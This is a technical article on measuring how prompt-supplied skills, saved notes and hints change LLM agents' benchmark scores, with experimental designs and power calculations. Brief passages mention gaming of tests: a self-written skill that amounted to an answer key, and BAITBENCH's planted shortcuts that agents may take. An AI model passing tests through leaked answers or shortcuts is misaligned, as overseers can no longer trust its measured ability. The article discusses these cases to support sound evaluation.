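The form of the advice appears to matter less than whether the model gets any. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) rewrote skills for some of the SkillsBench tasks as either concrete checklists or general principles. Both models tested did better with a skill than without one, but checklists didn't reliably beat principles. Evaluators therefore can't assume that advice in a prompt won't affect scores just because it lacks detailed steps.

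### Do newer models gain less?

Developers can train models to follow common advice even when the prompt doesn't include it. If they do, adding that advice to the prompt should help newer models less. Most experiments compare weaker models with stronger ones rather than older models with newer ones, and their results conflict.

Some studies found that weaker models gain more from skills. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills raised the score of the small model Gemma 4 E4B by 14.2 points on generative-AI work and that of GPT 5.4 by 3.1. Each model answered in a single call with no tools, so the result may not hold for agents. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports larger relative gains for the smaller models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. But its design favours the condition with skills, and the Nemotron models barely gained.

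In TextQuests, by contrast, the models that got furthest without the hint booklets were also among those that gained most from them. *MMG2Skill* (2026) likewise found that strong models still benefit. Its system turns public how-to guides into skills and keeps revising them, and scores rose in all 18 combinations of model and field. GPT-5.5 gained 6.67 points on games, much less than a Gemini model's 33.33.

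One of the games involves crafting sticks from bamboo. Agents without the guide tried the usual wooden-plank recipe and used up their steps searching for wood. The guide included the bamboo recipe, which a reminder to be thorough would not have supplied.

Among the 15 SkillsBench models that ran in OpenHands, the pass rate without skills had almost no correlation with the gain from adding them (about −0.14). The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also gained least, perhaps because it couldn't carry out the instructions. Without it, the correlation is −0.48, so the stronger of the remaining models tended to gain less. Some of that tendency is an artefact, because a model that does badly without skills by chance will appear to gain more from them.

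The gain also differs between successive models from the same company. In OpenHands, it fell from 11.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 8.4 for Opus 4.8, but rose from 16.8 for MiniMax M2.7 to 23.3 for its successor, M3.

The kind of advice may explain part of the disagreement. Reproducing a bug and testing edge cases are standard practice in programming. Developers train their models heavily on programming, and software was among the fields with the smallest gains in SkillsBench. However, even a very capable model may not know where to find flood thresholds. Newer models may therefore need fewer reminders of good working habits but still benefit from specialist procedures and task hints. To test this, researchers would have to give successive models from one family the same advice, one kind at a time.

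## Lessons and notes from earlier attempts

People wrote most of the advice in these experiments, but a scaffold can also have a model write it. After the agent attempts a task, a model reviews the record and summarises what helped and what went wrong. The scaffold stores the summary and adds it to later prompts as a lessons section.

Suppose an agent is repairing the invented bill-splitting program, tries a refund and finds that a cent is still missing. It might save the lesson "Refunds reach the rounding code as negative numbers." If the next task involves the same program, the model won't have to discover this again. A pass on the second task depends partly on what the agent did during the first, and the evaluator must decide whether that counts as the model's own work.

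### How ACE builds a playbook

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, ACE, which divides the work among three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which existing notes helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and any feedback, then extracts lessons. The Curator turns these into short entries, and ordinary code adds them to the playbook.

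Each entry records one strategy, fact or common mistake, and how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful. The code also compares entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates.

These small edits avoid a problem that Zhang, Hu and colleagues found in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model rewrites all its notes at once. In one AppWorld run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored without notes.

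ACE can build its playbook offline from a separate set of training tasks, then use the finished version on the test tasks. It can also work online, where the agent attempts each test task with the current playbook and updates the playbook before the next task. In either setting, the researchers can show the Reflector the correct answers or withhold them.

The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld and two financial benchmarks, FiNER and Formula. The model labels terms in company filings with one of 139 categories in FiNER and does financial calculations in Formula.

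| Notes | Correct answers shown | AppWorld (%) | FiNER (%) | Formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Offline | Yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| Offline | No | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Online | Yes | – | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Online | No | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

The same model played all three roles, so no stronger model could have added knowledge to the notes. Reviewing the attempts also seems to matter, since putting worked training examples straight into the prompt raised the AppWorld average only to 46.0%.

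Having the correct answers made little difference on AppWorld, where the agent can see whether its code ran. FiNER gives no such signal, and without the answers, the offline gain on it shrank from 7.6 points to 0.4, while online notes made the model worse. Formula improved a lot with or without the answers, so lacking them isn't always a problem.

The main AppWorld result for online learning is 59.5%, higher than the 56.1% in the table, but the higher-scoring agent began the test with a playbook from the training tasks. An evaluator who wants to know how much a model learns during the test itself needs the lower figure.

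### Who gets the credit

What a gain says about the model depends on who wrote the notes and what they had seen.

| Source of the notes | What a gain shows | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| The model, during the same task | It can learn about a task while working on it | The model, helped by the note-taking procedure |
| The model, from earlier test tasks | It can improve over a series of similar tasks | The model and the procedure, for the series as a whole |
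| The model, from separate practice tasks | It can turn practice into advice that works on new tasks | The model and the procedure |
| Another model | It can use the advice | Both models, and the procedure |
| People who have seen the test | It can follow the advice | Mainly the people |

Some of the performance is due to the procedure even when the model writes every word, because people decided when the model should review its work, what it should look for and how to store the results.

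*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) measured the effect of saved notes separately from that of the instructions. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, for example 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with the full Dynamic Cheatsheet instructions but notes that were always empty, and 99% when it could save notes from one puzzle to the next.

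Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote a short program that tries every combination, saved it, and used it for nearly every later puzzle. The 99% therefore measures performance across the whole series and is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would do on a single puzzle with no notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went through the same procedure but kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and its score rose only from 12% to 14%.

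Claude gained more on the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, where its accuracy rose from 23% to 50%. The model got no feedback on which of its answers were right, so it had to judge for itself what was worth saving.

Notes from practice tasks support a broader claim if they also help on new tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using a method that revises the whole scaffold, including its prompts, tools and memory. They split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for revising the scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The average final-test score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

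Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the revisions had overfitted to the practice tasks. But the revisions may never have helped much. When the team revised and tested on the same tasks, single-attempt scores rose by only 2.1 points on average, and a final test of 34 tasks is too small to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain.

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied guidance written by one model for another, varying the writer and the user separately. Each of seven models wrote guidance based on records of other agents' runs. On each of three benchmarks, the average gain from the best writer's guidance was at most 3.1 points higher than the gain from the worst writer's. On SkillsBench, guidance from the small model Qwen3.5-9B raised scores by 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for guidance from Claude Opus 4.6.

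Which model used the guidance mattered more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points from the guidance, Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus already passed most of the tasks, while Qwen3-32B often failed to open the guidance or stopped following it partway through.

The writer may still matter in other settings. All seven writers worked from records of what the user had tried, and those records may have contained most of what was worth writing down. A strong model that had solved the tasks itself could add much more.

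Sometimes people who have seen the test write the notes, as Anthropic did for Claude's "known failure modes" on τ²-bench. The model still has to follow the advice, but a higher score isn't evidence that it could have found the mistakes and worked out how to avoid them, because people did that for it.

### Advice written before any attempt

SkillsBench also tested whether models can write useful guidance without first attempting the task. In one session, a model read the task, inspected its files and wrote skills for tasks of that type, but was told not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

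| Agent | No skills (%) | Self-written skills (%) | Expert skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered the scores of all three agents by 8 to 12 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports an average loss of 1.3 points in an earlier release of the benchmark. The two releases differ in their tasks and models, but self-written skills did not raise the average score in either.

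Li and colleagues read a small number of runs with extreme results to find out why. In one Claude run, the writing session used up the time for the task, even though the model had already produced a correct solution and put it in a temporary folder. In another case the skill insisted that a file's measurements were in millimetres, and the agents that followed it submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the scorer to accept the millimetre reading too.)

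In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that were read, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. Bad advice in the skills can't mislead an agent that never opens them, so it probably explains only part of the loss. It's safer to conclude that self-written skills didn't help than that they lowered scores by 8 to 12 points.

The ACE results are consistent with this. A model that writes advice before trying a task can use only its existing knowledge and the files it can see. If it wrongly assumes that the measurements are in millimetres, that mistake goes into the advice. ACE writes its notes after an attempt, when an error message or a failed command may have exposed the mistake. This explanation fits the small gains that Lin, Wu and colleagues found on SkillsBench itself when the writers could read records of earlier runs. It also fits the decline on FiNER when ACE had neither correct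 answers nor any other reliable signal.

*Continual Harness* (Feng, Karten and colleagues, 2026) reports how a scaffold of the same name performed on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to discover each game's rules. The scaffold relies almost entirely on feedback. It starts with no hand-written knowledge of the games, not even a legend for the map's colours. As the model plays, it can save facts, write small programs for useful sequences of moves, and create helper agents for particular jobs.

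After the agent reaches a new level, loses a game or takes a set number of steps, a model in a separate call rereads the record of play and revises all of this material, including the system prompt. Each saved fact has a confidence rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something the agent has repeatedly confirmed. These ratings address the problem in the millimetre example, where a guess was written into the guidance as fact.

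Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.54% with Continual Harness and 8.25% with Hermes, another scaffold that can save skills. Saved programs supplied 62% of the moves under Continual Harness. With Hermes, the model kept rewriting similar programs and rarely saved one.

The model deserves credit for discovering the rules of the games and writing the programs, while people designed the regular reviews and the confidence ratings. The comparison can't show how much the notes contributed, because the scaffolds differ in other ways and each was run only once per game.

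Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the same games, using another scaffold with its note-taking switched off and then on. The score rose from 43.3 to 59.3 for Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 21.1 to 25.9 for GPT-5.6 Terra. When the agents could also write their own skills and tools, the scores reached 77.5 and 38.2. These games are unfamiliar and give detailed feedback on each move, so an agent has a lot to learn within a single task.

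### How notes can distort a score

Lessons from a benchmark's own tasks may not help with other tasks, so the evaluator should freeze the notes and run the agent on new tasks. A random split may not be enough, because tasks from the same project can end up on both sides, and a lesson about that project's rounding code, for example, would still help on the test side. On SWE-bench Verified, the evaluator could build the notes from some of the 12 projects and test on the rest. *Evolve Where It Matters* describes *SkillLearnBench*, which already groups its tasks into families, so an evaluator could hold back whole families in the same way.

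Freezing the notes is easier if the scaffold keeps a history of them. *Prime Agent* (2026) stores notes for the current session separately from notes for later ones, and records what triggered each edit. An evaluator could use such a history to trace a lesson to the task it came from, or to restore the notes as they were before the test.

Notes can also leak information about the correct answers. The most successful self-written skill that Li and colleagues examined came from a task about a web page whose layout kept shifting. The skill named the faulty components and listed every page element that the tests check. Claude passed with this skill and failed with the one written by experts, but only because the model had written an answer key for that one task.

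Evaluators can search a model's notes for a task's file names, special numbers and expected outputs, as SkillsBench does with expert skills. They can also keep the tests hidden from whatever writes the notes, and score each task before its record can influence the notes, as Lin, Wu and colleagues did. Rerunning the procedure without correct answers, as in the ACE experiments, shows how much of the gain depends on them. A model can fairly learn from the answers to practice tasks, but if it sees the answers to test tasks as it works through them, it gets help it may not have in real use.

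When notes carry over from task to task, the score also depends on the order of the tasks and on luck. Suppose a model solves 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles until it finds the program, and all of them afterwards. If it finds the program on puzzle *k* of 100, its expected score is

(0.19*k* + 100 − *k*) / 100.

The figure is 96% if the discovery comes on the fifth puzzle and about 60% if it comes on the fiftieth. The ACE experiments used the same shuffled order for every method, which makes the comparison fairer but can't show how much the results would change with a different order. The evaluator should repeat the test with several orders.

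A sudden change in the kind of task can also make old lessons misleading. After each task in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), the agent revises the notes it just used, which corrected some outdated or overly general lessons.

The tasks also stop being independent, so the usual margin of error is far too small. For 99 successes on 100 independent puzzles, the standard error would be about 1 point. But a single discovery produced most of GPT-4o's successes, and on another run it might have come much later or not at all. A better estimate is the standard error of the scores from several runs of the whole series, each starting with empty notes.

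Making notes usually takes extra attempts, which can raise a score by themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues allowed each method five attempts per Terminal-Bench task, without access to the tests. A single attempt with the original scaffold succeeded 68.2% of the time. The success rate was 67.4% after five rounds of revising the scaffold, and 72.3% when the model made five separate attempts and picked the best one. A gain from notes should therefore be compared with the gain from the same number of attempts without notes.

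Finally, the evaluator can give one model's notes to another. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nearly every Game of 24 puzzle once it had GPT-4o's program, its score of 14% would mean that it hadn't thought of writing such a program, not that it couldn't use one. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because good notes may still fail with a model that can't follow them. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that notes lose some of their value when they are passed from a strong model to a weak one.

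## Designing a test that isolates the supplied strategy

An evaluator who gives one model another model's notes changes only the text the model reads. Apart from random variation, any change in the model's score must come from the notes. The same method works for other strategy text, but comparing runs with and without it doesn't show why the score rose. The advice may be good, but any procedure might have made the model more methodical, or the model might have reacted to the longer prompt. Separating these explanations requires four versions of the prompt.

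### Four prompts

The first version contains interface help only. To make it, the evaluator removes every line that the audit classified as strategy text. The other three versions each add one passage. For the invented bill-splitting program, they might look like this:

| Prompt | Added passage |
|---|---|
| Interface only | None |
| Strategy | "Reproduce the bug before you edit the code. Then test edge cases." |
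| Irrelevant text | "The program's documentation uses British spelling. The team meets on Tuesdays." |
| Wrong strategy | "Edit the code before you run it. Then test the reported bill." |

The three passages should have about the same number of tokens and the same layout and position in the prompt. The irrelevant passage should be believable but useless. Nonsense might make the model suspect a fault and investigate it, while an unrelated instruction would give it extra work.

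The wrong strategy has to be plausible, like something a hurried programmer might write. A repair that follows the wrong strategy above could easily handle the reported $10 bill correctly but fail on the refund. The strategy shouldn't contain false information about the interface, because a wrong submission command would make runs fail for reasons unrelated to strategy. Models can react to a particular wording, so it helps to write two or three paraphrases of each passage.

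Each comparison between the prompts answers a different question:

| Comparison | What a difference shows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and interface only | The total effect of adding the passage | A different model, tool or task as the cause |
| Irrelevant text and interface only | The effect of a longer prompt | Nothing about the strategy itself |
| Strategy and irrelevant text | The effect of what the passage says | Length alone as the cause |
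| Strategy and wrong strategy | The effect of the advice being right | The idea that any procedure would have done |

Suppose model B passes 40 of 100 tasks with interface help only, 60 with the strategy, 41 with the irrelevant text and 33 with the wrong strategy. B is clearly following the advice, and its gain depends on the advice being good. If B passed 57 with the wrong strategy, most of the gain would come from something other than the strategy being correct. Perhaps both passages simply prompted B to run the program. In the logic-problem experiment described earlier, a misleading procedure similarly helped almost as much as the correct one.

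A score of 40 with the wrong strategy could mean either that B ignored the bad advice or that the harm from the advice cancelled out a benefit from working in steps. Only the transcripts can show which happened.

### Keeping everything else the same

All four prompts need to be tested on the same dated version of the model, with the same settings, tools, tool descriptions, budget, tasks and scorer. Every run should start in a fresh container with no stored notes. Interleaving runs of the four prompts in random order is safer than finishing one prompt before starting the next, because a provider may change its service during the test.

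The rules of the task must stay the same too. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, a 2025 guide from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends stating all the rules an evaluator intends to enforce, and no others. CAISI has started to put rules in labelled blocks and keep hints out of them. This layout lets an evaluator replace the strategy text without accidentally changing a rule.

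Such an accident could matter, because a rule can also forbid a strategy. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known security flaws, barred models from looking up more information about the flaw. Human researchers would often download the program's source code and study it, so the new rule explicitly allows this. If only one of the four prompts had the new rule, the evaluator might mistake the rule's effect for the strategy's.

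Under a fixed token budget, adding a strategy to the prompt leaves fewer tokens for the rest of the run. The model processes the prompt again at every step, so a 500-token passage uses 50,000 tokens over 100 steps, or 2.5% of a two-million-token limit. The irrelevant passage uses the same number of tokens, which is another reason to include it.

A supplied strategy can also raise accuracy by saving tokens. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that when most failures come from interrupted runs, small gains in efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy. The evaluator should therefore count how many runs run out of budget with each prompt. If the strategy mainly reduces that number, it has made the model more efficient, and a larger budget might have raised accuracy as much.

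### How many tasks the comparison needs

Each task gets one run with each of two prompts, only one of which includes the strategy. A task scores +1 if only the run with the strategy passes, −1 if only the other run passes, and 0 if both runs pass or both fail. The gain is the average score across tasks.

Let δ be the true gain and *d* the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. The squared score is 1 on those tasks and 0 on the rest, so the variance of a task's score is *d* − δ². With *n* tasks, the standard error of the gain is

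√((*d* − δ²) / *n*).

At the 5% level, a result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to reach that mark, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ².

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a gain of 5 percentage points and expects the two runs to have different outcomes on 20% of tasks. Then only the strategy run passes on 12.5% of tasks, and only the other run passes on 7.5%. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620 tasks.

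That is more tasks than most agentic benchmarks have. With the same rate of disagreement and one run per prompt, the smallest detectable gain is about 5.6 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and about 13 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Many of the effects in earlier experiments were smaller than that.

Without pairing, each prompt would have its own set of tasks, and the evaluator would need more of them, about 1,560 per prompt if the pass rates were 50% and 55%.

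The figure of 620 tasks is for a single comparison. An evaluator who tests the strategy against all three other prompts has three chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by three, which raises the requirement to about 830 tasks. The evaluator can avoid the extra tasks by naming one main comparison in advance, probably strategy against irrelevant text, and treating the others as supporting evidence.

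#### What repeated runs change

Running each task several times with each prompt reduces the noise, but only part of it. Some of the variance comes from luck in individual runs, and the rest comes from real differences between tasks, since the strategy helps more on some than on others. If σ² is the part due to luck and τ² the part due to tasks, *k* runs per prompt change the formula to

*n* = 7.84 × (τ² + σ²/*k*) / δ².

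For illustration, let luck account for 0.15 of the 0.1975 and real differences between tasks for the remaining 0.0475.

| Runs per task with each prompt | Tasks needed | Total runs with each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 | 620 |
| 3 | 306 | 918 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,215 |
| No limit | 149 | – |

New tasks are therefore a better use of money than repeats, as long as more tasks are available. Under these assumptions, no number of repeats on only 89 tasks would be enough to detect a 5-point gain on tasks of this kind in general. If the claim covers only those 89 tasks, the differences between them are no longer a source of error, and enough repeats will detect a gain of that size.

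If each task is run several times, the evaluator should average the runs for each task and then compare those averages, because three runs on each of 200 tasks are not equivalent to 600 independent tasks.

### Giving hints one at a time

The four prompts can show that B needs some help, but not how much. Psychologists who test children measure this with a method called graduated prompts. The child tries a problem alone and, after failing, gets hints in a fixed order. Campione and Brown (1985) presented their approach to such testing, with some initial data, in *Dynamic assessment*.

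*Dynamic Testing in Practice* describes Campione and Brown's version, which scores a child by the smallest number of hints needed to solve the problem and does not aim to maximize performance. Some tests of this type order their hints from general to specific, so the result also shows which kind of help a child can use. *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs* (2025) recorded the number and type of hints for 66 pupils and compared these with teachers' estimates of what the pupils needed.

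Two children who both fail alone may be at very different distances from success. Campione, Brown and colleagues (1984) reported in *The zone of proximal development* that measuring what students can do with help adds information about how they will later perform in the same subject.

For a coding agent, the hints could follow the audit's classes, starting with a general habit, then a domain strategy, then a task hint. The evaluator runs every task at every hint level. The pass rates below are invented.

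| Hints so far | Latest hint | A passes (%) | B passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | "Check your work before you finish" | 60 | 43 |
| 2 | "Reproduce the bug before you edit the code. Then test edge cases." | 61 | 60 |
| 3 | A pointer for the particular task, such as "Have a look at refunds" | 80 | 79 |

B gains almost nothing from a general reminder but catches up with A when it gets a method. After that, both struggle to find the input that breaks the program. Testing with a single strategy prompt would have shown that B catches up, but not that the general reminder was too vague to help.

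The analogy with children fails in two ways. A child's response to hints may show how readily the child learns, and the child can use the lesson later. A model does not retain the hints, so the number of hints it needs measures only what was missing from the prompt.

The other problem is that a model can pass by luck after receiving a hint that didn't help. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing a task on any run, with or without hints. If the evaluator adds a hint after each failure and stops at the first success, the model has a 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, chance of passing by the third hint. The hints would seem effective, but four attempts without hints would have the same chance of success. The evaluator should therefore run every task at every hint level, including tasks the model has already passed.

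Each level should also start with a fresh run. A hint given mid-run reveals that the model's last attempt was wrong, and that information comes from hidden tests the model isn't supposed to see.

### Testing whether help removes an obstacle

It isn't always clear whether a line in the prompt is strategy text or interface help. Exam boards have a similar problem with accommodations such as extra time for candidates with dyslexia. Extra time is fair if it removes an obstacle unrelated to the subject, but it may simply make the exam easier.

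Researchers check this by comparing how much two groups gain. If extra time raises the scores of candidates with dyslexia much more than those of other candidates, it produces a differential boost, which suggests that slow reading was holding the first group back. If everyone gains equally, the exam was too short for everybody, and giving extra time only to some candidates would be unfair to the rest. In symbols, the differential boost is

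(*H*₁ − *N*₁) − (*H*₂ − *N*₂),

where *H* and *N* are average scores with and without the help, group 1 faces the obstacle and group 2 doesn't.

ComtradeBench suits this kind of test because GPT-4o often failed there by requesting page 0 when the numbering starts at 1. An evaluator could add the correct starting number to the prompt and rerun several models. This instruction should help GPT-4o a lot and do very little for models that already start at page 1. A similar gain for every model would suggest that the instruction does more than correct this error.

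The test has a serious weakness when applied to models, however. A candidate's dyslexia is diagnosed independently of the exam, but evaluators have no comparable evidence that a model's obstacle is irrelevant to the ability being measured. Without that evidence, they can easily mistake a missing part of the ability for an irrelevant obstacle. The checklist raises B's score by 20 points and A's by 1, which looks just like a differential boost. But B's obstacle is that it doesn't test edge cases unprompted, and for a claim about autonomous repair, doing so is part of the ability.

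The evaluator therefore has to identify the obstacle separately. For example, to test whether a model has trouble with an editing tool, the evaluator could ask it to make ten simple replacements in a text file, with no bug to fix. If the models that fail this check are the ones that gain from a note about the tool, the note is probably interface help.

Comparing two gains also takes more data than measuring one. If the two models' gains vary independently, their variances add, so detecting a 5-point difference between the gains takes about 1,240 tasks instead of 620.

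### Giving every model the same preparation

B may lack the habit of testing edge cases only because its developers trained it on fewer examples of bug fixing. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), a paper on testing AI agents with tasks from animal research, explains that researchers interpreting an animal's success must likewise consider its earlier training and its familiarity with the set-up. Developers rarely publish their training data, so an evaluator usually can't account for a model's earlier training, but can instead give every model the same preparation before the test.

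Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They tested 56 base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report training practices that prepare a model for such tests.

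Newer models often use more computation in training, which improves scores by itself. The analysis therefore fitted this equation to the accuracy *A* of each model:

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r* + ε

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *c*ₑ is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, *r* is the score from guessing, and ε is noise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

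Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned copies of older models only, to see whether preparation alone could produce the same kind of lead.

| Comparison | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
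|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after fine-tuning all of them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies over the original older models | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after fine-tuning both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead disappeared once all the models had the same preparation. Older models gained far more from that preparation, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on a lot of similar material. The second experiment supports this explanation because it deliberately created a lead of about the same size and then removed it.

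Further tests suggest that the newer models had become better at the multiple-choice format, at least on MMLU. The standard versions of ARC and HellaSwag show the model a question without the answer choices, then check which answer it rates as the most likely continuation. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Converting MMLU to the format without listed choices reduced their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

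*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later tested whether equal preparation makes rankings more consistent. The study ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's own training examples. It measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

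The selection of benchmarks may have helped a little, because the study left out six that showed anomalies in fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. All the models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple choice.

#### Why a shared prompt is not equal preparation

The obvious equivalent for agents is to give every model the same strategy text. This is much easier than fine-tuning, which some companies don't readily allow and which requires training tasks that many benchmarks no longer provide. But a few lines in a prompt prepare a model much less than 100,000 examples do, and some models use strategy text better than others. In TextQuests, the same hint booklets helped Gemini 2.5 Pro far more than Grok 3 mini.

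Giving both models the same preparation also measures something different from unaided performance. With the checklist, A passes 61 tasks and B passes 60. Following Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, an evaluator could conclude that A's original lead came mostly from preparation. That matters to a company that plans to train or instruct its model anyway. But a user who gives the model only a bug report still gets better results from A, whether A's good habits come from superior reasoning or from thousands of practice repairs.

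### Reading the transcripts

The evaluator also has to read the interface-only runs on the same tasks, because a run with the strategy prompt can't show what the model would have done without it.

Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles for analysing such records: decide what the analysis should establish, make sure the records are complete, check the labels against human judgement, and only then relate the labels to the scores. For this test, the records must include the full prompt as the model received it, every action, the tool output and the final score.

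The labels need a rubric, a written rule that two readers would apply in the same way. "Did the model follow good practice?" is too vague. A better rule would be "Before submitting, the agent ran its changed code on at least one input of a different kind from the one in the report." Running the code on a refund would satisfy this rule, but rerunning it on the reported $10 bill wouldn't. Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting with a broad question, reading example transcripts, and narrowing the rule until the answers are clear.

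Most teams can't read hundreds of long transcripts, so a language model usually has to apply the rubric, and its labels can be quite unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues manually checked the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench and found 25 faulty. They also had two models look for faulty tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 but also flagged 9 sound tasks, and GPT-5 found 23 and flagged 12 sound ones. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. An earlier manual check by a team at Amazon matched the one by Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks.

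CAISI got better results by using several reviewing models and rewriting the rubric wherever they disagreed. It also gave the models examples of what should and shouldn't count, and had them cite message numbers so that a person could check their work quickly. Whatever the method, the final accuracy check should use transcripts that weren't used to write the rubric.

How much reviewers should know about a run depends on the question they are answering. CAISI told its reviewers whether each run had succeeded, because they found this hard to work out from the transcript. When reviewers are labeling strategy, it is better to hide both the result and the added passage. A reviewer who has just read "test edge cases" in the prompt may be too quick to label something in the run as an edge-case test.

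#### From labels to causes

Suppose the labels for 100 tasks come out as follows:

| Model and prompt | Runs that tested an edge case | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| A, interface only | 88 | 60 |
| A, strategy | 94 | 61 |
| B, interface only | 35 | 40 |
| B, strategy | 92 | 60 |

Model A already tests edge cases without advice, so the instruction is nearly redundant for it. Model B usually tests them only when told to. This comparison is about as close as an evaluator can get to knowing whether a model would have found the strategy alone, but it only gives rates across tasks. To see how often B tests edge cases unprompted on a particular task, the evaluator would need several interface-only runs of that task.

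The extra testing may not have caused the extra passes. Suppose that with interface help only, B passed 21 of the 35 tasks on which it tested an edge case (60%) and 19 of the other 65 (29%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) is about 2.1. Kirgis and colleagues warn against treating such a figure as a causal effect. B may test edge cases mainly on tasks it understands well, and it would pass more of those even without the tests.

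The experiment avoids this problem because the evaluator, not the model, decides which runs get the advice, so the passage caused the gain from 40 to 60 passes. The labels can then help explain that gain. If testing an edge case raised B's chance of passing from 29% to 60% on every task, 92 runs with such a test and 8 without would produce about 58 passes. The actual number was 60, so the extra testing could account for nearly the whole gain. A prediction of 45 would have meant that the passage also worked in some other way, for example by getting B to reproduce the bug.

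Transcripts are especially useful for the wrong-strategy prompt. If they show that B still runs the program before editing it, B did not follow the advice, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the advice was harmless.

### Common mistakes

If a team tries ten versions of the advice in its prompt on a benchmark and reports the best score, some of that version's lead will be luck, and some may come from a fit to those particular tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them, lists repeated use of the same test set as a form of contamination. This contamination can happen even if nobody on the team looks at the test questions, because every score provides some information about the test. The team should write and choose its advice on separate development tasks, then freeze it.

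The choice of development tasks also affects what a gain means. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of agents that learn from experience, has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five practice tasks and five test tasks. If the practice tasks show the exact procedure the test requires, an agent may improve only by reusing a template. If the two sets have nothing in common, a lack of improvement doesn't show that an agent can't learn. *GDPevo* therefore spreads individual rules across the practice tasks and combines them in new ways in the test. Strategy text from development tasks should likewise be tested on tasks that call for the same method but differ in their details.

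Scaffold upgrades often combine a better prompt with better tools, and the tools alone can make a large difference. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity evaluation in which installing missing Python packages improved performance by 10%. Even a careful team can overlook such a difference. CAISI discovered from transcripts, not from the benchmark's documentation, that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. If both the prompt and the tools have to change, the evaluator should test all four combinations of old and new prompts and tools.

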